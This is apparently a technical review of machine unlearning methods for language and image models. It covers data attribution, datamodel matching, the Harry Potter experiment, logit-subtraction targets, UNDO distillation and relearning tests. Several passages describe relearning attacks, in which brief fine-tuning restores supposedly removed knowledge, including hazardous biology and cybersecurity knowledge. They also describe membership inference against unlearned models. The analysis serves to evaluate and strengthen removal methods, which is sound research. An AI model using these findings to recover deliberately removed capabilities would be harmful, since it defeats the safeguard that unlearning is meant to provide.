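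These results are stronger for fine-tuning data, which a model sees last, for relatively few steps and usually at a low learning rate. If a company fine-tunes a model on customer records and has to remove some of them, there is good evidence that it can predict the effect on a given loss. No experiment here shows an accurate prediction for a document that the model saw early in pretraining. Attributing only the last few hundred steps doesn't help, because the calculation treats the checkpoint at the start of those steps as fixed, so the prediction still includes whatever the model had already learned from the document.

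Individual scores also depend heavily on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks was almost unrelated to the earlier one, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A developer who retrains the base model therefore can't reuse the old scores.

### Related documents

Deleting a random 1 per cent of the data rarely removes related documents together. It removes both of two near-duplicates only about once in 10,000 times, so a high LDS gives almost no information about how accurate the predictions are when both are removed. Unlearning requests often cover groups of related documents, such as every page about one person.

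The earlier example of two near-identical cat photographs shows the problem. The margin falls from 3 to −1 only if both are missing. When both have full weight, slightly lowering the weight of one hardly changes the margin, so the influence functions are close to 0. MAGIC would therefore predict no change whether one photograph or both were removed, which is correct for one but off by 4 for both. DM-Direct was right for removing both but wrong for removing one. For memorised material with several copies in the forget set, MAGIC's error is more serious than DM-Direct's, because the target would leave the memorised answer in place.

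In one experiment with related data, Lee and colleagues started from the checkpoint where arithmetic skill first appeared, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight epochs. When they chose the blocks at random, the model solved an average of 148 of the 200 test problems. When they removed every worked example, also 3,200 blocks, it solved none. Format may explain part of the drop, since only the worked examples looked like the test.

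In the 100-step tests, the average influence score of each kind of data was small and changed sign between checkpoints. Adding up scores like these wouldn't have predicted the total loss of a skill. The researchers don't treat this as a test of MAGIC, because removing a whole category over eight epochs goes far beyond the small changes for which the scores are valid. But such removals are common in unlearning.

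In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) argues that methods that add up the effects of single examples may work for random deletions but fail for "removing many closely-related examples". Such a method could do better by including higher derivatives, which describe how the effect of one example changes when another is missing.

### 2.5 billion logits

MAGIC predicted 32 numbers for Gemma-2B, one loss per question. Datamodel matching needs a target for every logit, which came to 21,000 for 100 forgotten and 2,000 retained CIFAR-10 photographs. A language model has far more logits, one for every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text. One hundred forgotten documents of 500 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 50,000, therefore have

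100 × 500 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion logits,

about 119,000 times as many as in the image experiment, before the developer adds any retained text.

Each output requires its own backward pass through training. At three training runs per output, the 21,000 image targets would take 63,000 runs, compared with the equivalent of 10,000 for the datamodels, and the language targets would take 7.5 billion. If the forget set comes from fine-tuning data, a "run" means only the fine-tuning stage. Even then, predicting a single output takes more computation than repeating that stage without the forgotten documents, and repeating it gives every logit at once.

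MAGIC can therefore save computation only if the developer reuses its results. One backward pass gives the influence of all training examples on one output, so the developer can use the same pass for any number of forget sets. This is useful for a fixed list of test questions but less so for matching, because most of the targets concern the forgotten documents, which differ from request to request.

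### Many outputs from one pass

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure the influences on a weighted sum of many outputs as easily as on a single output. They arrange the influences in a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each training example, measure a limited number of well-chosen weighted sums of rows, and estimate every row from the results. Each backward pass also requires a forward pass, which measures how strongly every output relates to that sum.

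They tested this on 500 next-token predictions by their 92-million-parameter model, which match unlearning more closely than the loss on a whole text does. Calculating all 500 rows exactly gave an LDS of 0.995. SPELL, the better of their two methods for this purpose, scored 0.55 with 100 backward passes and 0.39 with 50. These lower scores may still be high enough to be useful, since Georgiev and colleagues obtained useful targets from datamodels with an LDS of 0.5 or below. However, chance differences between training runs lowered the datamodels' scores and did not affect SPELL's.

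LDS may not be the right criterion. Matching minimises squared errors, so accuracy matters most for the outputs that change most. The other method, MAGE, concentrates on the outputs that depend most on the training data. With 300 passes for 600 outputs, it had an LDS of 1.00 on the most affected quarter and 0.43 on the least affected. But the outputs in this test were losses, which barely respond to changes once the model is certain of a token. Logits may respond more evenly, which would reduce the benefit of concentrating on some of them.

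Even at one pass for every five outputs, 2.5 billion logits would require 500 million passes. Gunn's approach uses forward passes, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of outputs. A backward pass finds the influence of every training example on one output. A forward pass finds the effect of one change in the data, such as removing a particular forget set, on every parameter of the model, which gives the effect on any logit. A forward pass for a known forget set would also take more compute than retraining, so Gunn makes the passes in advance, in random directions, and later combines them to approximate the effect of removing whichever examples someone requests. The calculation includes higher derivatives, so it doesn't assume that effects add up.

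The number of passes and the number of stored models both grow with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 requires 100 of each, and an error of 0.01 requires 10,000. Gunn proves that the method works if the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, but has checked this condition only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. If stability held for large models, the number of logits would no longer be the main obstacle. Gunn cautions that predicting the effect of a deletion isn't a complete solution to unlearning and that careless use can harm privacy.

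### Fewer targets

A developer could instead predict less about each document. The table gives the number of targets for the same 100 documents.

| Quantity predicted | Targets | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Every logit | 2.5 billion | Nothing, on these texts |
| Ten logits at each position | 500,000 | The other 49,990 tokens |
| Probability of the true token | 50,000 | How the other tokens share the rest |
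| Loss on the whole document | 100 | Which tokens account for the change |

MAGIC is most accurate at predicting the loss on a whole document, but that loss is a poor target for fine-tuning. Suppose retraining would raise it by 30 nats. The increase could come from ten names, each with a loss 3 nats higher, or from all 500 tokens, each 0.06 nats higher. Fine-tuning towards the total could make the entire text slightly less likely while barely changing the loss on the names.

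Predicting the probability of each true token solves that problem and also prevents overshooting. The developer would have to predict the probability or the margin, rather than the token's logit alone, because the probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. But the target doesn't specify which tokens gain the probability that the true token loses, so fine-tuning could make rewordings of the same fact more likely, as gradient ascent can.

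Many token positions hardly need a target, because any competent model predicts "the" or a comma about equally well. Chen and colleagues found a way to look for the other positions with little compute. They found that the size of an output's gradient at the end of training ranked outputs almost exactly by how strongly they depended on the training data, with a correlation of 0.996 for their language model. This ranking shows which tokens are sensitive to the training data in general, but not which are sensitive to a particular forget set.

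Ten logits per position would cover most of the probability in ordinary text and specify plausible alternatives as well as the true token. The developer has to choose the ten tokens before knowing which ones the retrained model would rank highest, and the obvious choice is the original model's ten most likely tokens. Those are least reliable where the original model has memorised the text, because it gives one name nearly all the probability and its ranking of the rest may carry little information. If a retrained model would give high probability to a name that the original ranks 400th, none of the ten targets would raise that name's probability.

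## Estimated next-token targets: the Harry Potter experiment and its successors

Predicting every logit of a language model through data attribution takes far more computation than retraining, so some researchers estimate the targets with less computation, often from the trained model's own predictions. The best-known attempt predates datamodel matching. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-chat with about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, compared with the more than 184,000 GPU-hours Meta had spent pretraining the model.

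Eldan and Russinovich had little success with gradient ascent. Lowering the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", for example, would make "Hermione" the most likely next word. They therefore estimated what a model trained without the books would have predicted for each token in them, and they call this estimate the generic prediction.

### How they made the labels

Eldan and Russinovich trained a second copy of the model further on the books, which made it more inclined to continue any text in a Harry Potter style. The tokens whose logits rise in this "reinforced" copy are probably the ones that depend on the books. For each possible next token, the generic logit is

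v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline),

with α = 5. The maximum means that the formula can lower a logit but never raise it. Suppose only three tokens could follow "Harry went back to class, where he saw":

| Token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Generic logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
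| Hermione | 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Sarah | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

"Sarah" now has the highest logit and becomes the label. With α = 1 the label would still be "Ron", and with α = 3 it would be "Hermione".

The formula fails when further training only reorders the names. If the reinforced copy gives "Hermione" a higher logit than "Ron" at some point in the story, the logit for "Ron" may not rise, leaving "Ron" as the label. The formula also fails when the original model already gives a name a probability close to 1, because further training then changes little.

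Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second technique. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They substituted these into each passage, ran the original model on the altered text, and used its predictions as labels for the unaltered text. The model thus learns to continue a sentence about Harry as it would continue one about someone called Jon. Without further changes, this would also teach it to write "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'", so they left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the logits of substitutes that had already appeared.

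The final method uses the predictions for the altered text as the formula's baseline and keeps only the highest-scoring token as the label. About 150 gradient steps were enough.

On 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On 30 prompts, the average probability of next tokens specific to the books fell from 0.244 to 0.006. After unlearning, the model described Harry Potter's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". It still wrote fluent text, unlike models that collapse under gradient ascent. Its general abilities declined only slightly, with its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, falling from 0.577 to 0.557.

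Both techniques contributed. The formula alone had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's friends. Substitution alone could reach the same familiarity score, but the HellaSwag score then fell to 0.54.

### What later tests recovered

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They published the model so that others could look for more.

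*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gave Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model trivia questions about Harry Potter, and it did about as well as the original model. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily elicited facts, including who wrote the novels and that Snape teaches at a school of magic. An odd string of tokens also made the model produce a line of Dumbledore's. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) likewise concludes that removing Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich reported.

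These tests show that the model kept much of its knowledge, but they don't show how far it was from a retrained one. A Llama-2 retrained without the books would still have trained on encyclopedia articles, film reviews and fan discussions. It would probably name Ron and Hermione as Harry's friends and answer many of the trivia questions. So the original model's answer to the prompt about friends was probably closer to the retrained model's than "a talking cat and a dragon" was.

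### A generic continuation is a different target

Eldan and Russinovich tried to imitate retraining without the books, but their labels approximate the predictions of a model that treats "Harry Potter" as an ordinary name. They acknowledge that the method may also remove what the model learned from other sources, such as the Wikipedia article, and suggest restoring that knowledge through further training.

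The labels also come from a model that was trained on the books. After the substitutions, a passage still has the same plot and much of the same wording, so the model may continue it from memory with the new names. Nothing in the method sets α to match a retrained model, either. The researchers used familiarity scores to search for good settings, but a lower score is not always closer to the retrained model's.

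Keeping only the top token loses further information. If a retrained model would give "the" a probability of 0.3 in some context, fine-tuning on target probabilities would move the model toward 0.3, but fine-tuning with "the" as the only label pushes it toward 1. After the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57 in 120 steps, and the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero. Nobody knows whether a retrained model would give either final probability.

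Eldan and Russinovich also applied the method to a version of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic data, after adding the books to its training data. The ordinary Phi-1.5 hadn't trained on the books, so its predictions could have served as an approximate reference for comparison. They reported only that the results resembled those for Llama-2.

If the forget set entered training late, a checkpoint saved before then could supply targets directly, because it contains no trace of the forget set. But the checkpoint also lacks everything the model later learned from retained data, so matching it on all inputs would remove that too. The developer would still have to predict what the later retained data changed.

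### Subtracting one model's logits from another's

Later designs also build a target by adjusting the trained model's logits, but without renaming anything. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, show that several of them share one form. Each uses a stand-in for the trained model, with next-token probabilities a, and a stand-in for the retrained model, with probabilities b. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

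log target = log trained + η · (log b − log a),

where η sets the size of the correction. If both stand-ins were perfect and η were 1, the target would equal the retrained model's output. The stand-ins needn't be good models, because an error that they share cancels in the subtraction.

| Method | Stand-in for the trained model | Stand-in for the retrained model | How η is set |
|---|---|---|---|
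| ULD | An assistant trained on the forget set | Equal probability for every token | By hand |
| UCD | A model trained on the forget set | A model trained on the retain set | By hand |
| T3 | The trained model | The trained model, reweighted by a classifier | Fixed at 1, with a separate temperature |
| Datamodel matching | The datamodel's prediction for the full training set | Its prediction for the retain set | Fixed at 1 |

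*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) introduced ULD, which subtracts an assistant model's logits from the main model's. The assistant learns the forgotten documents by ordinary training, so its loss can't grow without bound as it does under gradient ascent. On retained documents, it is trained to give every token the same probability. Subtracting equal logits from all tokens changes no probabilities, so the main model should behave as before on those documents. On the forgotten material, the assistant's logits determine which tokens to lower and the developer chooses by how much, so the result doesn't estimate what a retrained model would write.

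UCD is more closely tied to retraining because one of its two auxiliary models was trained without the forget set. It saves computation only if the auxiliary models are much smaller than the main model or take much less compute to train. The method then assumes that removing the forget set from training changes the auxiliary models' predictions in roughly the same way as it would change the main model's.

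T3 uses Bayes' rule to multiply the trained model's probability for each token by a classifier's estimate of the chance that the continuation comes from retained data, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the trained model gives a forgotten name probability 0.9 and all other tokens combined 0.1, and the classifier gives the name a 0.025 chance of coming from retained data and the other tokens a 0.9 chance. The products are 0.0225 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. If the classifier were perfect and the trained model reproduced its data exactly, the result would be the true distribution of the retained data. A real retrained network only approximates that distribution, and it may differ most on rare subjects.

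Dine and Furon also prove that if b is closer than a to the distribution of the retained data, on average over all inputs, then any η up to a limit they compute makes the target at least as close to that distribution as the trained model was. A developer can check whether b is closer than a on held-out retained data, but not on the forget set, where the correct probabilities are unknown.

They argue that this gap matters little because the forget set is usually a small fraction of the data, and in their image tests few or no bad pairs of stand-ins passed the check. But the forget set then barely affects an average over all inputs. Suppose it makes up 1 per cent of the data, and b is better than a by 0.01 nats on retained inputs but worse by 0.5 nats on forgotten ones. On average, b is still better by about 0.005 nats, so the condition holds even though the correction is wrong on the material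 the developer wants to remove.

### An independent test of datamodel matching

Dine and Furon tested datamodel matching on a classifier that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two broad groups of five classes each. The forget set was every aeroplane. They measured the KL divergence from a retrained model on the aeroplanes, in nats:

| Network | Before unlearning | Datamodel matching, 1,000 models | Grouped version, 200 models |
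|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features with a linear classifier | 5.46 | 5.44 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.09 | 2.61 | 0.62 |

The standard method hardly unlearned anything. Its datamodels come from models trained on random halves of the data, and a random half nearly always contains about half of the aeroplanes, so none of these models shows what happens when all the aeroplanes are missing. In the grouped version, Dine and Furon included or excluded each class of photographs as a whole, which gave far better predictions with a fifth as many models.

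Georgiev and colleagues succeeded with forget sets of up to 500 related photographs, a tenth of the number of aeroplanes. A request to remove a series of books, or everything about one person, may be more like removing the aeroplanes. The grouped version can handle such a request only if the developer chose suitable groups before training the models.

Dine and Furon also stopped training the grouped models early to make the datamodels inaccurate. For the DINOv2 classifier, the divergence was then 2.69 with η = 1. Their procedure for choosing η selected 2.38, which reduced the divergence to 0.33. The right scale η therefore depends on how the developer trained the models behind the datamodels, so one fixed value may not suit every case.

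### Attribution without a target

Some unlearning methods for language models use data attribution but don't predict any outputs. *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set how strongly to forget each example. An example's score is the inner product of its loss gradient with the average gradient on the retain set. A high score means that forgetting the example would also harm retained data, so it gets a lower weight. The weights are proportional to e^(−score/τ) and average 1, and τ controls how much they differ. For two examples with score/τ values of 0 and 1, the weights are about 1.46 and 0.54.

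On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, these weights raised gradient ascent's score on retained questions from 0.18 to 22.40 out of 100, a large improvement on a collapsed model but still a poor result. The weights change how fast each loss rises, but not where it should stop. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) do something similar for single tokens. They hide the nouns in a question, find the answer tokens whose probabilities change most, and concentrate the forgetting on those.

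The reinforcement learning method of Lu and colleagues has a fixed goal, an attribution score of zero for every response. In their example about an invented author's books, the classifier gave 0.9998 to the original model's answer, 0.006 to the retrained model's made-up title and 0.28 to the word "keen" repeated. The retrained model's answer therefore scores better than gibberish. But many other answers would also score near zero, so a low score doesn't identify what the retrained model would write.

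Lu and colleagues compared the results with retrained models. This was practical because they removed only fine-tuning data, and retraining took between 20 minutes and about 2.7 hours. Besides TOFU, they used 8,000 scientific abstracts, from which they removed 400 on one subject. The table gives ROUGE-L recall.

| Model and data | Part | Original | Retrained | Lu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
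| Llama-2-7B, TOFU | Forgotten | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| | Retained | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, TOFU | Forgotten | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| | Retained | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B, abstracts | Forgotten | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| | Retained | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstracts | Forgotten | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| | Retained | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The method nearly matched the retrained model on TOFU's forgotten questions, but on the abstracts it forgot too little and also damaged performance on the retained text. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the larger dataset and the longer texts, which average 223 tokens instead of 60. Judged by a membership inference attack on Llama-2, unlearning left most of the evidence that the model had trained on the forgotten abstracts. The attack scored 0.91 on the original model, 0.88 after unlearning and 0.58 on the retrained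 model, where 0.5 is chance.

### Small errors add up over a long text

An image classifier produces one output per photograph, so an error in its target affects only that output. A language model produces a text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let P be the retrained model's distribution over texts and Q the unlearned model's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the divergence becomes

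KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ E[KL(P(next token | text so far) ‖ Q(next token | text so far))],

with the sum over positions and the average E over texts written by the retrained model. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore amounts to 2 nats over 200 tokens.

An error of 0.01 nats is small for a single token. If the retrained model gives each of two words a probability of 0.5, an unlearned model that gives them 0.57 and 0.43 has about that divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(KL/2), which is 7 percentage points for 0.01 nats. Over a 200-token text generated by the retrained model, an average error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats, for which the bound is 100 points and so gives no constraint. The log-likelihood of such a text is on average 2 nats higher under the retrained model than under the unlearned one, which corresponds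 to a factor of about 7.4 in likelihood.

Retraining noise adds up in the same way. Two models retrained with different random choices also differ slightly at every token, so 2 nats would be a good result if such models typically differed by that much. A developer needs at least two retrained models to measure this difference.

A developer who could predict the retrained model well on any given text still couldn't compute the sum above, because it averages over texts that the retrained model would write, and sampling those requires the retrained model itself. The developer can instead add up the divergences over the forgotten documents, but those documents contain the original wording at every position.

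In Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning data, the labels replace the books' names with generic ones, but the text before each label is always unaltered. The model may therefore learn to write "Sarah" where the book has "Ron" without being trained on what should follow "Sarah", and its errors there don't affect the loss. Targets from datamodels would have the same problem if the developer computed them only on the forgotten documents.

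No published work appears to have tested datamodel matching on a generative language model. Georgiev and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, as did Dine and Furon. Lu and colleagues ruled out datamodels for their own method because fitting them requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. The closest experiment is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which fine-tuned small language models towards the real outputs of a retrained model.

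## Korean and arithmetic: a model that matches its retrained counterpart relearns quickly

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* applies oracle matching to language models and adds a test that the image experiments lacked. Once the outputs matched, the researchers fine-tuned the models on forgotten material and measured how quickly the lost skill returned. Such relearning can reveal knowledge that remains in the weights but no longer affects the outputs.

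The researchers wanted to remove capabilities rather than particular records, so they chose two broad skills that were easy to leave out of training. They trained one model on English and Korean web text and tried to remove its Korean. They trained another on four arithmetic operations, written as equations and short word problems, and tried to remove multiplication and division.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
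|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Training of the full model | 1 billion English and 1 billion Korean tokens | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text, about 100 million tokens |
| Training of the retrained model | 1 billion English tokens | 1,000 steps, with more English in place of multiplication and division |
| Full model on retained material | Loss of 4.94 nats per token | 87.5% correct |
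| Full model on forgotten material | Loss of 3.47 nats per token | 86.75% correct |
| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

Korean made up half of the language model's training data. Multiplication and division made up only about an eighth of the arithmetic model's training data, because most of it was English text.

### The comparison

In each setting, the retrained model was the teacher for two students. One started as the full model, which already had the skill, and the other had the same design but started from random weights. Training minimised the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and each student's, on both retained and forgotten material. The divergence fell close to zero for both students.

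The matching here took far more training than oracle matching on image classifiers, which used less than 5 per cent of the computation of retraining. The language students went through all the English and Korean training data once, and the arithmetic students trained for 1,000 steps, as many as the full model. So the matching was long enough to change the weights.

The researchers then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on forgotten material for 500 steps. For Korean, this was less than 1 per cent of the Korean text the full model had trained on. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each step, to imitate someone trying hard to restore the skill.

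The matched full model regained its skill much faster than the retrained model, in both settings and at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the retrained model. In an online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers mention that even the retrained model reached 50 per cent in the arithmetic setting. Relearning scores are therefore informative only when compared with a retrained model's.

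The student with random starting weights processed the same Korean text as the matched full model and learned the same targets about equally well, so neither the text nor the targets can have taught it much Korean. The matched model must therefore have kept something from its original training.

### Equal outputs from different weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output on a forgotten input be v × w, where w detects the input and v connects the detector to the output. In the full model both weights are 1, so the output is 1. The retrained model was never trained to use the detector, so its w still has a small random value of 0.1, its v is 0 and its output is 0. Any model with v = 0 matches that output, whatever its w. Suppose matching ends with v at 0 and w still at 1. The gradient on both weights is now zero, so further matching changes neither.

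If both models then relearn an output of 1, with loss ½(vw − 1)² and a step size of 0.5, their outputs are:

| Relearning step | Matched model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.028 |

The gradient on v is proportional to w, so v grows ten times as much in the matched model's first step as in the retrained model's. The output is the product of v and w, so after that step it is a hundred times as large in the matched model. The matched model already has the detector and only has to reconnect it, whereas the retrained model has to build one.

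The vanishing gradient that prevents overshooting therefore also leaves the detector in place. If a model with the right outputs lies close to the trained one, as Georgiev and colleagues inferred, the short distance makes matching fast but may also make relearning fast.

Bruce Lee, the Korean and arithmetic study's first author, gives a similar explanation in a later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. He argues that a network's capabilities share the same weights, so removing one would mean rebuilding much of the network, whereas fine-tuning can just stop that capability from showing. He acknowledges that he has no formal argument that this must happen.

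The targets in this experiment were the retrained model's actual probabilities for every possible next token. Datamodel matching tries to predict such outputs, and even perfect predictions would only reproduce them, so better data attribution can't be expected to prevent fast relearning. KLoM wouldn't detect the problem, because it compares the models' margins before any further fine-tuning.

### Later evidence and the limits of the experiment

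Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model or published a direct rebuttal, but several papers from 2026 support the distinction between a model's outputs and its internal representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that a model can pass output tests while its internal representations still differ from a retrained model's. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* reports that the further a model's internal features were from a retrained model's, the more its behaviour differed from the retrained model's after relearning. The researchers also directly restored missing features and removed surplus ones, which they consider stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

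*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods at points where their models had almost the same accuracy on the forgotten material and similar losses on Wikipedia text. One model still regained more of the forgotten knowledge than the other. This is weaker evidence than the Korean experiment, because equal accuracy is a much looser match than equal probabilities for every token.

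Slow relearning can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Two versions that had lost the target knowledge without much general damage regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others regained little because unlearning had ruined them. A model that can no longer learn anything would look resistant, so a relearning test has to check that the model still works. The matched models in the Korean and arithmetic experiment don't raise this concern, because their outputs on retained material were nearly the same as the retrained model's.

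The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the forgotten skills took up a large share of their training. Removing a hundred documents from a large model is a different problem. The documents probably leave less structure in the weights than a whole language does, but a retrained model could also learn them quickly, so the gap in relearning speed between the unlearned and retrained models might be smaller or harder to measure. The experiment shows that matching outputs doesn't guarantee slow relearning, but not how large the gap would be for an ordinary deletion request.

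### UNDO: damaging the weights and repairing them

Since the starting weights cause the weakness, the researchers tried discarding them. They first suppressed the skill in the full model with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs. This method doesn't need a retrained model as a teacher.

The researchers' preferred suppression method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it processes forgotten text. It raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, close to the ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45 nats that even guessing over the Gemma tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens would give. The English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gradient ascent with a retain term pushed the Korean loss to 35.1, far worse than even guessing.

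Students of the suppressed models relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models themselves, and some were nearly as slow as the retrained model. Their resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the suppression. In the arithmetic setting, RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations, left 6.8 per cent accuracy on the forgotten operations and 62 per cent on the retained ones, compared with 1.3 and 80 per cent for MaxEnt. RMU's student was less resistant to relearning than MaxEnt's.

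Training a student from random weights takes about as long as retraining, so the researchers devised a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It keeps part of the suppressed model's weights:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N.

Here N is a set of random initial weights, α between 0 and 1 sets how much damage to do, and β scales the noise. The suppressed model is unchanged when α = 0, and the student starts from entirely random weights when α and β are both 1. In most experiments β was 0.1, so with α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Nearly all of this change comes from shrinking the original weight. The researchers found that α affected relearning much more than β did.

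The damaged model then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on retained material, or has gone through the training data once. More damage slowed relearning, but the repair also took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model's resistance to relearning using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining takes. Closing half the gap between the suppressed model's resistance and the retrained model's took about 30 per cent.

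At full strength, UNDO saves only a fifth to two fifths of the computation needed for retraining, so a developer loses most of the saving that makes matching attractive. UNDO also reduces labelling, since the suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find every relevant document. That reduction is valuable for removing a capability but hardly helps with a deletion request, because the developer already has a list of the records.

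UNDO doesn't imitate the retrained model's outputs either. On Korean text, its teacher spreads probability evenly across tokens, while a model trained only on English would still give some tokens higher probability than others. A developer could in principle use datamodel matching to produce the teacher and then apply UNDO. The student trained from random weights on the retrained model's real outputs is the ideal version of this combination, and it matched those outputs and relearned slowly. With predicted outputs, the student would also learn the prediction errors, and the developer would need compute for both the predictions and the repair.

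The results were less encouraging on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 0.55 to 0.49 with α = 0.25. With α = 0.6 it fell to 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Other methods offered a similar balance between slow relearning and general ability. The researchers blame insufficient repair, which used only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent as many as the model's original training.

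One critic in the online discussion called it "brutally expensive" to use 30 per cent of the compute for retraining and get half the resistance. He had hoped for nearly full resistance at 1 per cent, and suspected that noise aimed at the right weights might achieve it. The researchers agreed that targeted noise was promising, and said the extra step would add less compute for companies that already distil their models. Lee is more pessimistic, and suggests in the essay that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible in dense networks. Lee and the others disagree about whether a skill occupies weights that someone can find and damage separately. The experiments can't settle this because they spread noise over the whole network.

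*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) uses a related idea to get closer to a retrained model's behaviour. Its method, SHIFT, scored within 0.019 of the retrained model on average, 3.7 times closer than NPO, the next best method. The scores measure memorisation and usefulness before any further fine-tuning, so they don't show whether SHIFT also slows relearning.

### Does fast relearning matter for deleted records?

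Someone who wants data removed for privacy can reasonably object that the Korean test measures the wrong thing. If a model's outputs reveal no more about a person's records than a retrained model's would, people who can only query the model learn nothing extra. Korean isn't private, and anyone with enough Korean text can teach it to any model. A person who fine-tunes a model on a deleted record already has that record.

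Successful data removal can also leave a model with some ability to relearn. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) points out that a model retrained without some fine-tuning data can still recognise the deleted material from its pretraining or from related retained data. The test is therefore whether the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained one.

The privacy reply is weaker if fine-tuning on some data can recover other data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* warns that part of the forget set may be enough to reveal forgotten information that the model still encodes. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on a separate, harmless dataset, which ideally wouldn't happen with a retrained model. Whoever does the fine-tuning could then learn something new. Even someone who already has a copy of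 a record might be able to tell from the speed of relearning that it was once in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that fast relearning isn't limited to broad skills. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten questions about TOFU's invented authors. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" quickly recovered the answers. Their own method resisted relearning better, though not as well as retraining. None of these models had matched a retrained model's outputs first, so the experiment doesn't show how datamodel matching would perform on particular records.

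The risk depends on who can change the weights. A company that keeps its model private and doesn't let customers fine-tune it may need only the outputs to match. A company that publishes the weights lets anyone run the relearning test. Georgiev and colleagues recommend matching partly for models that a developer gives to others, but the recipients may still be able to recover the forgotten behaviour with a little fine-tuning.

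## Invented facts: an audit of unlearned language models against retrained ones

Relearning requires access to a model's weights. Someone who can only send the model questions can more simply ask for the same fact in different words. Yang and Yeung (2026) tested for this in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small language models a few invented facts, trained matching models without the facts to be forgotten, and compared 820 unlearned models with the matching ones.

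### Four facts to forget and four to keep

Yang and Yeung continued pretraining a base model for 200 to 250 steps on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, each in three phrasings. Each fact linked a subject to an object, and because it was invented, no model could have learned it in its original pretraining. Four facts formed the forget set, and the other four had to be retained. To get the retrained model, they repeated the same training from the base model without the four facts in the forget set.

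The retained facts make the task harder, because without them a developer could unlearn perfectly by going back to the base model. Going back raises the loss on the retained facts to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model.

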